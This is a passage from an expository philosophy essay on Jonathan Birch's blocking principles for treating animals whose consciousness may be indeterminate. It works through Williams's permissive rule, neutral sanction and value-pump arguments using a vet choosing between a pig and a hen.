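# How to Treat a Being When There Is No Fact About Whether It Is Conscious: Blocking Principles and Consistency Over Time

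## Why there may be no fact about whether an animal is conscious

A blocking principle is a rule for deciding how to treat a being when there is no fact about whether it is conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) introduced the term in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, which argues that a popular theory of the mind implies there is no such fact for many animals, including birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses.

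A vet has one dose of painkiller and two injured animals, a pig and a hen. Each guards its wound and has stopped eating. The hen's injury is slightly worse, so the hen should get the dose if both animals feel pain, but the pig should get it if the hen feels nothing. On Birch's argument, there may be no fact about which of these descriptions is correct, although most people would assume that one of them is, even if scientists cannot yet determine which. The vet still has to choose which animal to treat.

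### Moral status, consciousness and indeterminacy

A being has moral status when at least some of its interests matter morally in their own right. A tractor has no moral status, since people's reasons not to wreck it come from the farmer who needs it. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache but not with hair growth, and a being is conscious if it is capable of such states. Being awake is not enough, because patients in a vegetative state, fish and insects all sleep and wake, and it still makes sense to ask whether they feel anything.

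A claim is indeterminate when there is no fact about whether it is true. Robert Williams (2014) writes in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* that "Sometimes, the facts run out," and gives the example of a patch of colour somewhere between red and orange. Someone who sees the patch in good light and still cannot say whether it is red is not missing information. We can make the word "red" precise in several ways that all fit how people use it. Each way is called a sharpening, and the patch is red on some sharpenings but not on others. By contrast, we are merely ignorant of how many feathers the hen has, because there is a definite number and a patient person could count them. The usual advice to someone in the vet's position, to gather evidence about hens and weigh the probabilities, assumes that the question has an answer.

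### The higher priority principle

Birch links consciousness to moral status through what he calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, if a being's interests register in its conscious experience, for example because the being feels bad when something thwarts them, those interests deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. Much of the principle's appeal comes from hospital cases. When doctors discover that a patient they had thought permanently unconscious is sometimes conscious, they give more weight to her interest in food and water, and this seems right.

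The principle is a comparison, and it leaves open what the interests of the non-conscious being are worth. Hedonic utilitarians, and followers of Tom Regan's theory of animal rights, hold that a being without consciousness has no moral status whatever. Others grant some status to plants, or to foetuses that cannot yet feel. Both camps can accept the principle. An earlier draft of the paper, Birch (2021), *Ethics and the Mind-Body Problem*, describes a "step change" in moral status, which may be a step up from nothing or a step up from some more basic status. Nor does the principle fix the size of the difference. On one reading conscious interests have lexical priority, so that no number of non-conscious interests could ever outweigh them. On another they merely count for more, by some finite "consciousness multiplier". (The vet's case assumes a multiplier large enough to make up for the hen's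 slightly worse injury.)

Birch wants this neutrality so that people with different moral theories will accept his starting point. It also means that indeterminacy about consciousness is a worse problem for some of them than for others. If there is no fact about whether a hen is conscious, a hedonic utilitarian has to say there is no fact about whether its interests count at all, while someone who thinks even plants matter can say that the hen's interests count and only their weight is indeterminate.

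An interest "registers", in the sense used here, when its owner experiences its being promoted or thwarted, and Birch proposes that this gives the interest priority. Representing things as good or bad is not enough, because a system can do that without feeling anything. Birch cites experiments by Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller sums did, even when the amounts appeared only subliminally. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, a program that learns from reward signals, also represents value, and few people think that it has a claim on us. Consciousness by itself does not seem to be enough either. A creature whose whole mental life was a faint impression of brightness, an example Birch takes from Andrew Lee, would hardly deserve priority on that account. David Chalmers's imagined "Vulcan" thinks and perceives consciously but never feels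 good or bad, yet it would still be wrong to destroy it for no reason. Birch's proposal covers the Vulcan because it has goals and is aware of how they fare. Animals that cannot reflect on goals can still experience their interests being promoted or thwarted through valenced experiences, which are those that feel good or bad.

Many animals already meet part of this condition. Birch describes a 2021 study in which R. J. Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The animals groomed the injection site, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They also came to prefer chambers where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid chambers where they had been injured. Similar evidence exists for birds, and it suggests that the hen represents its injury as bad and acts accordingly. This evidence doesn't settle whether the hen consciously feels the injury, and under the higher priority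 principle the vet's choice depends on the answer.

### One concept, two candidates

Materialists about the mind hold that conscious states are physical states. A main reason, which Papineau sets out in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, is that physics seems to be causally complete: physical events have physical causes, so a non-physical pain could make no difference to what a body does. Yet pain does not strike anyone as a pattern of brain activity. Type-B (or a posteriori) materialism explains this by holding that consciousness is physical but our concept of it is not a physical concept. To think of pain "from the inside" is to call up the experience and think *that* experience, much as quotation marks pick out the word between them. Such a thought does not involve the concepts of neurons or causal roles, so nobody could work out by reflection alone which brain state it refers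 to. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau compares this to the identity of Cary Grant with Archie Leach, since we need evidence to learn that the two names refer to one man.

Unlike the illusionist, the type-B materialist accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists. On this view, when the vet asks whether the hen is conscious, the question can refer to a real physical property. But there may be more than one such property. Birch raises this problem by asking what could tie the concept of consciousness to just one.

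For most concepts, beliefs help fix what the concept refers to. People believe that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs, and this is part of why their concept picks out platypuses. But if type-B materialism is true, many of our natural beliefs about consciousness are mistaken, such as the belief that it is irreducible or that introspection reveals its whole nature. The beliefs that survive, such as that we often remember our conscious experiences, are not specific enough to single out one property. Experts can also fix what a word means for people who know little about its subject, as doctors do with "arthritis". But nobody defers to experts about what *this* feeling is, and textbooks on consciousness refer readers to their own experience. That leaves tracking, in which a person applies the concept to some of her own states, such as seeing a blue sky, and not to others, such as digesting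 breakfast. The concept then refers to whatever physical property the first group has and the second lacks.

At least two properties fit that description. One, which Birch calls F, is a functional property, meaning that a state has it because of what the state does in the system as a whole. According to global workspace theory, F would be entry into a kind of central exchange that makes information available for memory, speech and planning; rival theories place F somewhat earlier or later in the same chain. The other property, N, is the neuronal mechanism that carries out F in the human brain, perhaps a sudden "ignition" across many regions of the cortex. Birch assumes, and admits this is optimistic, that science will eventually agree on one F and one N. In humans the two always occur together, so a person who applies the concept to her own states never meets a case that would favour one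 over the other.

In other animals, F and N can occur separately. The evidence ties human consciousness closely to the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved after mammals had split from other lineages, so a hen is very unlikely to have N. It may well have F, produced by different tissue. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist whom Birch quotes, would not be surprised to find that all mammals and probably many birds and fish have evolved a workspace. Octopuses and insects could have one too, and a future robot might have F with no neurons at all. F and N are in effect two ways of making "conscious" precise. If the hen has F but not N, it counts as conscious only on the first, and if nothing in our use of the concept selects either, there is no fact about whether the hen is conscious. The pig has both properties, provided that N is common to all mammals. Birch leaves that open,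 so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that the pig is determinately conscious.

### Papineau's doppelganger and Carruthers's neighbourhood

Papineau's own version of the argument uses a more extreme case than a hen. He imagines a silicon "doppelganger" with the same detailed causal organisation as a human being but a different chemistry. When pricked with a pin, it has the structural property (S) that goes with pain in humans but lacks the strictly physical property (P) that also does. Asking the doppelganger whether it is in pain would not settle the matter, because its organisation matches ours and we know in advance that it will say "I am in pain" whichever property pain is. Taking its answer at face value would mean already assuming that pain is S.

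So far this shows only that we cannot find out. Papineau does not infer from this that there is nothing to find out, because that would require the mistaken doctrine that our concepts cannot reach beyond our evidence. His independent reason is the account of reference by tracking. If phenomenal concepts refer to what they track in human beings, and S and P always occur together in normal human beings, then nothing makes the concept refer to one rather than the other, and not even God could say whether the doppelganger is in pain. He borrows a comparison from Ned Block, in which a petroleum product arrives that looks and works just like the whale oil for which there is a traditional Eskimo word. The word applies to the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain origin and chemistry. Past usage had probably not decided between the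 two.

Many readers will object that pain, unlike oil, must be either present or absent. Papineau traces this objection to a lingering dualism, which treats pain as an extra property beyond S and P that the doppelganger must either have or lack. He holds that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and that the only open question is whether this is enough like human pain to fall under our word. This reply works better for pain than for consciousness itself, because granting that a being feels some way seems to grant that it is conscious. For consciousness, Papineau speaks instead of the doppelganger's "mode of being", and doubts that the phrase "like something to be" draws any sharp line through the range from cats and slugs to plants and stones. A convinced materialist can accept that, but someone undecided about materialism may well count it as a reason against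 the theory.

Peter Carruthers, another type-B materialist, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it would take to apply the concept to another mind. In his post *The Positive Semantic Argument*, a person moving to a new city visits a district and exclaims that this is the sort of neighbourhood to live in. She could not say exactly what she means by "this sort", but there is still an answer to whether a second district is of the same sort. It is if someone with exactly her dispositions to judge would, on seeing it, judge that it was. In Birch's retelling, her judgements might track both low deprivation and low gun ownership, which go together where she lives but not abroad, and her reactions to foreign districts could still reveal which of the two she had been responding to.

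The test breaks down when applied to another creature's mind. The concept of consciousness means something like "this sort of state", so to apply it to the hen we would have to ask what judgments a person's dispositions to judge would produce if they operated in the hen's mind. But a mind with those dispositions can think about its own experiences, so it is no longer a hen's mind. Carruthers concludes that the hypothetical question has no answer, and so there is no fact about whether the animal's states are conscious. He adds in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that we could stipulate how closely a brain must resemble ours, but we would be deciding where to draw the line rather than discovering where it lies.

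Carruthers's argument applies to more beings than Birch's. His example is a monkey, and he draws the same conclusion about human infants, so the pig would be in the same position as the hen, and none of the vet's patients would be determinately conscious. His rival candidates are also different, being functional properties at different grains of description, whereas Birch's are a function and its neuronal realiser. These conclusions do not trouble Carruthers because, as Simon reports in a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, he does not think consciousness is what matters morally.

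Both lines of argument have critics. Nicholas Shea would settle what the concept refers to by asking which property explains the successful inferences we make with it. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's case fails. *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (Barcellos 2025) attacks Carruthers's view as a form of nihilism.

### Mild and radical indeterminacy

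Some indeterminacy about consciousness is likely on most materialist views, apart from F and N. Suppose that consciousness depends on activity in a particular layer of the neocortex. The layers evolved by small steps, so at some stage there must have been animals whose cortex was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp boundary runs somewhere across an apparently continuous range of systems, or there are cases in between. He argues that anyone who accepts a mainstream naturalistic view of consciousness should reject the first three options. Objectors reply that nobody can conceive of a state that is neither conscious nor not conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that they set too demanding a standard for conceiving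 of one.

Birch calls this kind of indeterminacy mild. The in-between animals may all be extinct, since every living mammal clearly has a neocortex. If some survive, it is reasonable to expect, though not certain, that they are few, because scientists would have reason to look for a better category if theirs left most animals on its border. Schwitzgebel allows that the grey zone might be wide, perhaps stretching from jellyfish to lizards.

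Radical indeterminacy has a different source, and it affects whole classes of animals at once. The hen is not a borderline case, since it may be quite clear that its brain has F and lacks N. The vet could know every fact about that brain and still be unable to say whether the hen is conscious, because it is unsettled whether the question is about F or N. Papineau makes the same contrast when he says that whale oil is a better comparison for consciousness than baldness, where the difficulty is deciding where to draw a line along a scale.

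One can also argue for widespread indeterminacy without assuming type-B materialism. *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness*, the abstract of a 2018 conference talk, compares higher-order and first-order theories of consciousness. Higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious only if its owner represents herself as being in it, fit people's general claims about consciousness better than first-order theories do, but they fit worse with the cases in which people actually use the word. If neither family of theories does better overall, no fact decides between them, and whether a very large number of species are conscious, with crustaceans as the chief example, depends on which family one adopts.

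### From indeterminate status to a decision

Birch's argument, which takes type-B materialism as given, runs as follows.

1. If a being's interests register in conscious experience, they deserve higher moral priority than those of a similar-behaving being that is not conscious.
2. For many animals outside the mammals, whether their interests register in this way depends on whether their valenced states are conscious.
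3. The concept of consciousness is indeterminate between N, which these animals lack, and F, which many of them have.

So for many of these animals, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve the higher priority. Dualists can avoid this conclusion, at least in this form, because they believe in a non-physical property that fits our natural beliefs about consciousness, and the concept of consciousness can refer to that property. The third premise also depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. If hens turned out to lack F as well as N, they would be non-conscious on both sharpenings, and the vet could give the pig the dose without further thought.

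Suppose, though, that the hen has F. What the vet ought to do then depends on which sense of "ought" we mean. The objective ought concerns what morality requires, whatever the vet knows. If "conscious" means F, morality requires her to relieve the hen, and if it means N, morality requires her to relieve the pig. Since it does not determinately mean either, there is no fact about which animal she objectively ought to relieve. The decision ought concerns what she should choose when she deliberates. The two can differ even in ordinary cases of ignorance. A vet who cannot tell which of two vials holds the painkiller objectively ought to use the one that does, but she needs advice she can act on. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) sets out the parallel problem of how to guide an agent whose moral obligations are themselves indeterminate.

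The vet cannot leave the matter unsettled in her conduct as it is unsettled in fact. She gives the dose to one animal or the other, or to neither, and each of these is a way of treating the hen. If the decision ought were indeterminate too, practical reasoning about most of the animal kingdom would have nothing to go on, which Birch describes as a "meltdown". A blocking principle is a rule that prevents this, by taking an agent from indeterminate moral status to a determinate decision ought. Birch numbers the four that he considers. In his order, and with descriptive names, they are:

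- The permissive principle, which Birch adapts from Williams, lets an agent treat an indeterminately conscious animal as conscious or as non-conscious, as long as the agent's choices are consistent with one another over time.
- The equal-treatment principle requires the agent to treat the animal in all respects as if it were conscious wherever it might suffer.
- The lexical-priority principle requires the same treatment, except that the interests of determinately conscious animals always come first.
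- The extra-weight principle also has the agent treat the animal as conscious, but multiplies the interests of determinately conscious animals by a "determinacy multiplier" instead of always putting them first.

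## The permissive principle: treat the animal either way, then stay consistent

The permissive principle comes from a puzzle about a promise. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams adapts a case from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. You have told Mary that you will vote for her as party president, and you then learn that her rival Fred has much better policies. In the original version, you cannot remember whether you promised. In Williams's version, you remember everything, but your words were ambiguous and it was borderline whether you were sober enough to make a binding promise. No further fact about the evening would settle whether you promised.

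Suppose morality forbids breaking a promise, whatever the consequences. Then you ought to vote for Mary if you promised to, and for Fred if you did not. Since there is no fact about whether you promised, there is no fact about how you objectively ought to vote, but you still have to decide how to vote.

You could treat this like any other doubt and give the promise a probability of, say, a half. Williams agrees that this would be simple but finds it peculiar, because you have nothing left to wonder about or look into. Philosophers who think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate may still call your state ignorance. Williams's rule is for those who think there is no fact about where the boundary lies.

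### The rule

The rule relies on sharpenings. One sharpening of "promise" includes what you said to Mary and another excludes it. Every admissible sharpening must get the clear cases right, so a sober written pledge counts as a promise on all of them. Sharpenings must also respect the order of the unclear cases, so if a remark made after four drinks counts as a promise, the same remark made after three does too. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening and determinately false if it is false on every one.

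Voting for Fred is wrong on the sharpenings where you promised, and voting for Mary is wrong on the others. Neither vote is wrong on all of them, so neither is determinately wrong. Williams proposes that a choice is decision-permissible if and only if it is not determinately objectively impermissible. You may therefore vote for either candidate. If we assume that without a promise you ought to support the better candidate, then staying at home is wrong whether or not you promised, so you may not do that.

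The same reasoning applies to the vet's choice between the pig and the hen, whose injuries are slightly worse. Giving the dose to the hen is wrong only if "conscious" refers to N, the neuronal mechanism, and giving it to the pig is wrong only if the word refers to F, the functional property. The vet may give the dose to either animal, but she may not withhold it from both.

A stricter rule would permit only what is determinately right. It would forbid both votes and forbid the vet from treating either animal. Williams rejects such rules in his discussion of rival theories of indeterminacy, because the "ought" that guides decisions is meant to give advice people can carry out. Someone with only two options cannot follow a rule that forbids both.

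### Criticism from someone who takes no side

A rule to treat animals in alphabetical order would be easy to follow, so ease of following does not justify a rule by itself. Williams's justification concerns who could criticise the choice. Suppose you vote for Mary, and a friend blames you for doing what you ought not to have done. That blame is appropriate only if you ought not to have voted for Mary, which is true only if you made no promise. Your friend is therefore assuming that you made no promise, when there is no fact about whether you did.

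Neutral sanction is criticism that someone could make without taking a side on the indeterminate question. If the vet treats the hen, the pig's owner can fault her only by assuming that the hen is not conscious. If she treats the pig, the hen's owner can fault her only by assuming that the hen is conscious. An onlooker with no view on whether the hen is conscious has no grounds to object to either choice, but could blame her for treating neither animal, because that is wrong on both sharpenings.

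The critics' judgements about the hen are as groundless as the vet's own. If her only critics are people who have settled the question the other way, they disagree with her about which animal she should have treated, but they haven't shown that she was wrong to settle the question at all. She also had to settle it, whereas the onlooker can remain neutral because he has no painkiller to give.

This immunity is weaker than being right. Williams (2016) makes the difference explicit in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* by separating two kinds of permission. An act is strongly permissible if morality allows it, and there is no fact about whether our treatment of the hen is permissible in this sense. An act is weakly permissible if morality does not determinately forbid it. The permissive rule grants only this weak permission, so it doesn't establish that the act is morally fine. In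 his 2014 paper, Williams compares weakly permissible acts to decriminalised ones, which nobody will punish whether or not they remain illegal.

A critic who takes no view about hens might still object. Some philosophers hold that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about, and Williams notes that one could extend this thought from risk to indeterminacy. The critic could then blame the vet for failing to make sure that she did no wrong. But she could not have made sure, since the same complaint applies to treating the pig. The objection has force only where there is a safe option, and in those cases Williams also thinks that a good agent takes it.

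### Making up one's mind

Someone offered two equally good cupcakes can just pick one. She can toss a coin, and she doesn't disagree with a friend who picks the other. Williams thinks that acting on an indeterminate question, as the vet must, requires something beyond picking that he calls "mind making".

Mind making involves both action and belief. If you make up your mind to vote for Mary, you resolve to act, now and later, in line with the sharpenings on which remarks like yours are promises. (Whether a choice really binds later ones in this way is a separate question.) Williams thinks that in adopting this open-ended resolution, you also judge that such remarks are promises. He calls this a judgement call. A vet who treats the hen on this basis comes to believe that the hen is conscious.

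On Williams's account of truth, the vet can hold her new belief without contradicting her view that there is no fact about whether the hen is conscious. A belief is accurate if it is true on the one correct sharpening, but it is indeterminate which sharpening is correct. So it is indeterminate whether her belief is accurate, and she can hold it while admitting that it is not determinately true. Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Michael Caie, recommend an indeterminate belief instead, so that there would be no fact about what the vet believes either. Williams points out that this would not help her choose, because on Susanna Rinard's decision theory, which he finds the most persuasive for such beliefs, it would be indeterminate what she should do.

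For readers unwilling to form beliefs in this way, the 2014 paper also describes a thinner kind of judgement call, in which the agent keeps her actions in line with one sharpening without changing her opinion about the indeterminate question. Williams is attracted to the version that involves belief, but he does not want the rest of his theory to depend on it.

Mind making also suits these choices better than picking does because they are not ties. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie. If it makes no difference whether you donate to a charity by Visa or by Mastercard, and Visa then offers to add half a per cent, you should use Visa. Williams, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, observes that a small improvement often leaves a hard choice just as hard. Suppose a bag of goods would produce 20 units of artistic value at an arts charity or 25 units of relief at a homelessness charity.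 The only fact about the right exchange rate is that art gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with relief getting the rest. The arts charity then scores 8 against 15 at one end of the range and 12 against 10 at the other. Adding a point to its score makes these 9 against 15 and 13 against 10, and the choice is as hard as before. Similarly, if the dose would work slightly better on the pig, the vet would still have to settle whether the hen is conscious.

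The difference from picking also affects whether the vet may toss a coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relieving the pig is worth 10 units, and that relieving the hen is worth 12 if the hen is conscious and 2 if it is not. Suppose also that she ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.

| The vet's option | Value if "conscious" means F | Value if "conscious" means N |
|---|---|---|
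| Treat the hen | 12 | 2 |
| Treat the pig | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 11 | 6 |
| Treat neither | 0 | 0 |

Tossing the coin is worse than treating the hen on one sharpening and worse than treating the pig on the other, so it is determinately wrong and the rule excludes it. Splitting the dose fails for the same reason if half a dose does half as much good. Williams's own example uses a machine called the Cabinet, which he borrows from Peter van Inwagen. A person called Alpha steps in, and the machine alters him so much that there is no fact about whether Omega, who steps out, is the same person. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers him an investment that will pay out to Omega. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10. If he is not, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90. Tossing a coin, even with a small bonus, is worth 56 in the first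 case and −94 in the second, which is second best in both.

This result is strange because a judgement call is itself arbitrary. A vet who makes up her mind at random treats the hen as often as one who tosses a coin. Williams finds this "intriguing and puzzling" but defends the distinction, arguing that tossing a coin leaves the agent uncommitted. A vet who tosses a coin has no view about hens to guide her next decision, whereas one who has made up her mind does. That is a reason to care about the distinction only if it matters that her decisions are consistent over time.

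### From single acts to ways of treating an animal

The permissive principle, Birch's Blocking principle 1, lets an agent treat an indeterminately conscious animal as conscious or as not conscious, as long as the agent is consistent over time. Birch gives the same justification as Williams, that an agent who follows the principle avoids neutral sanction. The agent must be consistent because a neutral critic who cannot object to either treatment can still object to switching between them.

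Williams's rule applies to a single choice, such as voting for Mary or giving one dose of painkiller, while Birch's principle applies to a way of treating an animal, which covers every decision that affects it. The rule extends naturally from choices to policies. If "conscious" means F, then a vet who always treats hens as conscious does the right thing each time, at least as far as their consciousness is concerned. Her policy as a whole is therefore right on at least one sharpening, so it isn't determinately wrong. The same is true of a vet who always treats hens as non-conscious, if the word means N.

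But a policy can be permissible overall and still handle some situations badly. For example, a second vet who treats hens as non-conscious might have a spare dose of painkiller that expires tonight. She has no other patient, and giving it to an injured hen would take no effort. Under Birch's principle she may throw it away, as long as she is consistent. Yet she could give it to the hen without any chance of doing wrong. Birch's wording does not distinguish situations where an agent has to settle whether the hen is conscious from situations where she does not.

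### Which choices need a judgement call

Williams's work suggests how to draw this distinction. His 2016 paper returns to the Cabinet and imagines a broker offering Alpha goods in exchange for hard labour, which she can do herself beforehand or leave for Omega to do afterwards. Making Omega work is wrong if Omega is someone else. It is not determinately wrong, so it is weakly permissible, but it seems obvious that Alpha should do the work herself. Williams concludes that people who want to do right reliably will use merely weak permissions "as a last resort", avoiding judgement calls until their situation forces one on them. He makes the same point elsewhere with a choice between a blue spoon and a fork that is only borderline blue.

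Applied to the vet, this sorts her decisions into three kinds.

**Care that burdens nobody.** A vet may give a hen a dose that would otherwise go to waste whether or not the hen is conscious, because if it is not, the dose is only unnecessary. She therefore doesn't need to make a judgement call before giving it. Whether she may refuse depends on her moral theory. For a hedonic utilitarian, refusing is wrong only if the hen is conscious, so it is weakly permissible. Someone who gives non-conscious beings a little moral status should say that refusing is wrong whether or not the hen is conscious, because even a small interest is decisive when nothing weighs against it.

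Care that burdens only the carer is probably permissible too. Williams is tempted to think that people are allowed to discount their own interests, so that putting others first is determinately permissible. On that view, a shopper who pays more for eggs from hens kept in better conditions does nothing wrong even if hens feel nothing.

When the pig and the hen are equally badly hurt, the vet may treat either animal if both are conscious (assuming that equal conscious needs count equally across species), but she must treat the pig if the hen is not conscious. Treating the pig is therefore determinately permissible, and she can do it without denying that the hen is conscious. The rule does not exclude treating the hen, but that would be wrong on the view that the hen is not conscious, so the vet would be relying on a judgement call she did not need to make.

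**A greater need on the hen's side.** Here, as in the original case, the vet must make a judgment call, because each option is wrong on one sharpening. Alpha also has no safe option in another of Williams's Cabinet cases. She will receive her goods whatever happens, but she must choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, does forced labour in return. Beta's job would be much lighter. If Alpha is Omega, then Omega should work, because Omega will have had the benefit. If not, Beta should work, because Beta would suffer less.

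The hen's greater need requires a judgement call only up to a limit. Let *p* be the pig's need, *h* the hen's need, and *k* the consciousness multiplier. If both animals are conscious, the vet should treat the hen whenever *h* is greater than *p*. If only the pig is conscious, she should treat the hen only when *h* is greater than *k* × *p*. So she must make a judgement call when *h* is between *p* and *k* × *p*. If the pig's need is 10 and the multiplier is 6, that range is 10 to 60. Above 60, the hen should have the dose even if it feels nothing. For a hedonic utilitarian, or anyone who gives conscious interests lexical priority, there is no upper limit, so a judgement call is needed whenever the hen needs the dose more than the pig does.

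The permissive principle is easier to defend when it applies only to cases where every option open to an agent would be wrong on some sharpening. She can then settle the question of consciousness arbitrarily in those cases, and take a determinately permissible option in all others. I doubt a supporter of Birch's version would lose much by accepting this restriction, except the permission to neglect hens when caring for them requires no sacrifice.

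### Why the choice still feels uneasy

A vet who has followed this advice carefully may still feel bad about what she did, and Williams thinks she should. Some of this is ordinary regret. If you can save only one of two cats from a burning house, you will feel terrible about the other, but you need not doubt that you did the best you could. The vet does doubt this, and it is hard to see at first why she should. Having made her decision, she believes that the hen is conscious and so that treating it was right. She admits that the hen is not determinately conscious, but what she cares about is whether it was in pain, and she now believes it was.

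Williams attributes the trouble to how the vet reached that belief. Nothing in the evidence favoured it, and she could just as easily have concluded the opposite and treated the pig, which would have been wrong by her present standards. She therefore has to judge that she did the right thing by an unreliable process, much as an unreliable coffee machine sometimes makes excellent coffee. On this account, her unease is a reaction to a defect in her as an agent rather than in what she did, although she had no better method.

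The 2016 paper adds two sources of worry. First, a colleague with the same training and evidence might have treated the pig, and each must think the other made a mistake. Immunity from neutral criticism does not prevent this. Second, people who know they formed a belief unreliably are tempted to keep reopening the question. Williams reports Thomas Brouwer's suggestion that there may also be pressure not to reopen it, since doing so might force the agent to admit that she acted wrongly.

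Chang denies that borderline cases produce this lasting doubt. In her example, Jack has to sort Herbert, a borderline bald man, into a "bald" or "not bald" pile, and the result doesn't trouble him. Williams replies that nothing depends on where Herbert goes. When the same kind of question decides who has to suffer, people do feel torn, and settling it by tossing a coin seems callous.

Birch accepts that the permissive principle produces this reaction but thinks Williams's word for it, "queasiness", is too weak. If indeterminacy were mild, an arbitrary call would affect only the occasional later decision, but with radical indeterminacy, one call governs how an agent treats birds, reptiles, fish and invertebrates, and possibly future robots. That call may commit her to a long series of decisions that she would have considered impermissible had it gone the other way. Birch calls the result "profound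 unease" and thinks it gets worse when we imagine a bird that reasons as we do and makes its own call against mammals.

Williams's explanation can accommodate this, since it implies that the unease should grow with the stakes. Under radical indeterminacy, the agent's errors, as her opponents see them, also all fall on the same side. A colleague who disagrees with the vet about hens objects to every one of her difficult decisions, because she has to be consistent. If she made a fresh arbitrary judgement for each animal, he would object to about half of them.

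Birch does overstate how often this happens. He writes that the call constrains our choices whenever a mammal's interests conflict with those of a non-mammal that might be conscious. In fact, we don't need to make the call if the mammal's need is at least as great, and many everyday decisions, like the shopper's, offer a safe option. But a minister deciding whether to ban cages for laying hens has no safe option if the ban would raise food prices for families who can barely afford food. If hens are conscious, they may well have more at stake than those families, and if they are not, the families should come first. The permissive principle lets the minister decide by the same kind of arbitrary call as the vet, though the minister's decision affects far more animals.

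## Whether an earlier judgement call binds later choices

The permissive principle lets a vet treat hens as conscious or as non-conscious, but once she has made that judgement call, her later choices must agree with it unless her other relevant views change. This condition needs a defence. Her first choice was arbitrary, and nothing since has shown it to be correct, so it is unclear why it should affect how she treats the next hen.

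### Caprice and Randomize

Williams built his 2014 theory on a rule for single choices, which he calls Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson. The rule permits an act if and only if the act is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either keep his money or invest it before he enters the Cabinet. Williams then found that the rule went wrong when choices came one after another.

Caprice leaves open how Alpha should pick a sharpening. To test what else a theory might require, Williams imagines that the makers of the Cabinet wipe Alpha's memory and repeat the offer many times. If Alpha always refuses, however large the sum, he acts as if he were certain that Omega is another person, and if he always accepts, he acts as if he were certain of surviving. Neither pattern fits the belief that there is no fact about the matter. Accepting only above some fixed sum fits theories on which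 truth comes in degrees or Alpha is merely ignorant. The remaining option is for Alpha's choices to vary, so Williams adds a rule called Randomize, which sets the chance of choosing an act equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If "conscious" has two sharpenings of equal weight, a vet with a hard case would treat the hen in about half of such repetitions.

Suppose Alpha invests, giving up a party worth 10 units to him. The broker then offers to cancel the contract and refund half the money, enough for a party worth 5. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice permits it, just as it permitted investing. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, Omega gets nothing and Alpha is 5 units worse off than if he had refused at the start, whether or not he is Omega. If he made each choice by a separate coin flip, he would do this a quarter of the time.

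### A value pump for the vet

The vet can lose in the same way. To keep the figures simple, suppose she is a hedonic utilitarian, so relief for a hen has no value if the hen is not conscious. She has reserved this evening's only operating slot for the pig, which will get 10 units of relief. Another clinic offers to swap this slot for one that is suitable only for the hen, which would get 15 units. She accepts. She then accepts a third clinic's offer to swap that slot for a shorter one, which would give the pig 5 units.

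| What the vet does | Value if "conscious" means F | Value if "conscious" means N |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pig's slot | 10 | 10 |
| Makes the first exchange only | 15 | 0 |
| Makes both exchanges | 5 | 5 |

The first exchange is an improvement if the hen is conscious, and the second is an improvement if it is not. Caprice permits each. Together they halve the pig's relief and leave the hen with none, which is worse on both sharpenings than doing nothing. Philosophers call an agent who can lose out like this a value pump.

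In his 2017 paper, Williams gives this as the reason to be consistent. An agent who makes up her mind has to stick to it, he writes, "on pain of becoming a 'value pump'", and he notes that Ruth Chang had made a similar argument about choices between values that have no exact rate of exchange. A neutral critic can also use this argument, because she needs no opinion about hens to point out that the vet could have had 10 units of relief and ended up with 5.

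*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an older argument with the same structure, using two bets on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that she will be offered Bet B immediately after Bet A, and that she will learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both bets earns her $5 for certain, while refusing both earns nothing.

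Elga argues against the view that thin evidence can leave a rational person with a range of probabilities for H, say 10 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, Bet A loses $5 on average, and at 10 per cent, Bet B loses $7.50 on average, so under a rule like Caprice, this person may refuse each bet when it is offered. Someone with a definite probability would never refuse both, because Bet A is favourable whenever the probability of H is below 60 per cent and Bet B whenever it is above 40. If H is the claim that hens are conscious, the two sharpenings replace the ends of the range. The vet loses something she already had, whereas Elga's bettor passes up a gain, but each makes two permitted choices and ends up worse off than she needed to be, whatever the truth about H.

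Elga concludes that rational people have definite probabilities, not that they should keep their choices consistent. He argues that the imprecise view cannot be saved by a rule that assesses the two choices together and forbids refusing both. If someone who cares only about money has already refused Bet A, she stands to win or lose exactly what she would if Bet B were the only bet on offer. A rule that lets her refuse Bet B only when it is offered alone makes her choice depend on something she does not care about. This objection also applies to the permissive principle, which requires a past choice to make this kind of difference.

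### From whole plans to a running record

Williams nevertheless takes the approach that Elga rejects. He points out that two things can be permissible separately but impermissible together. For example, someone may be free to date either of two people without being free to date both. He therefore reads Caprice as a rule about courses of action. A course of action is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, and making both exchanges is best on neither sharpening.

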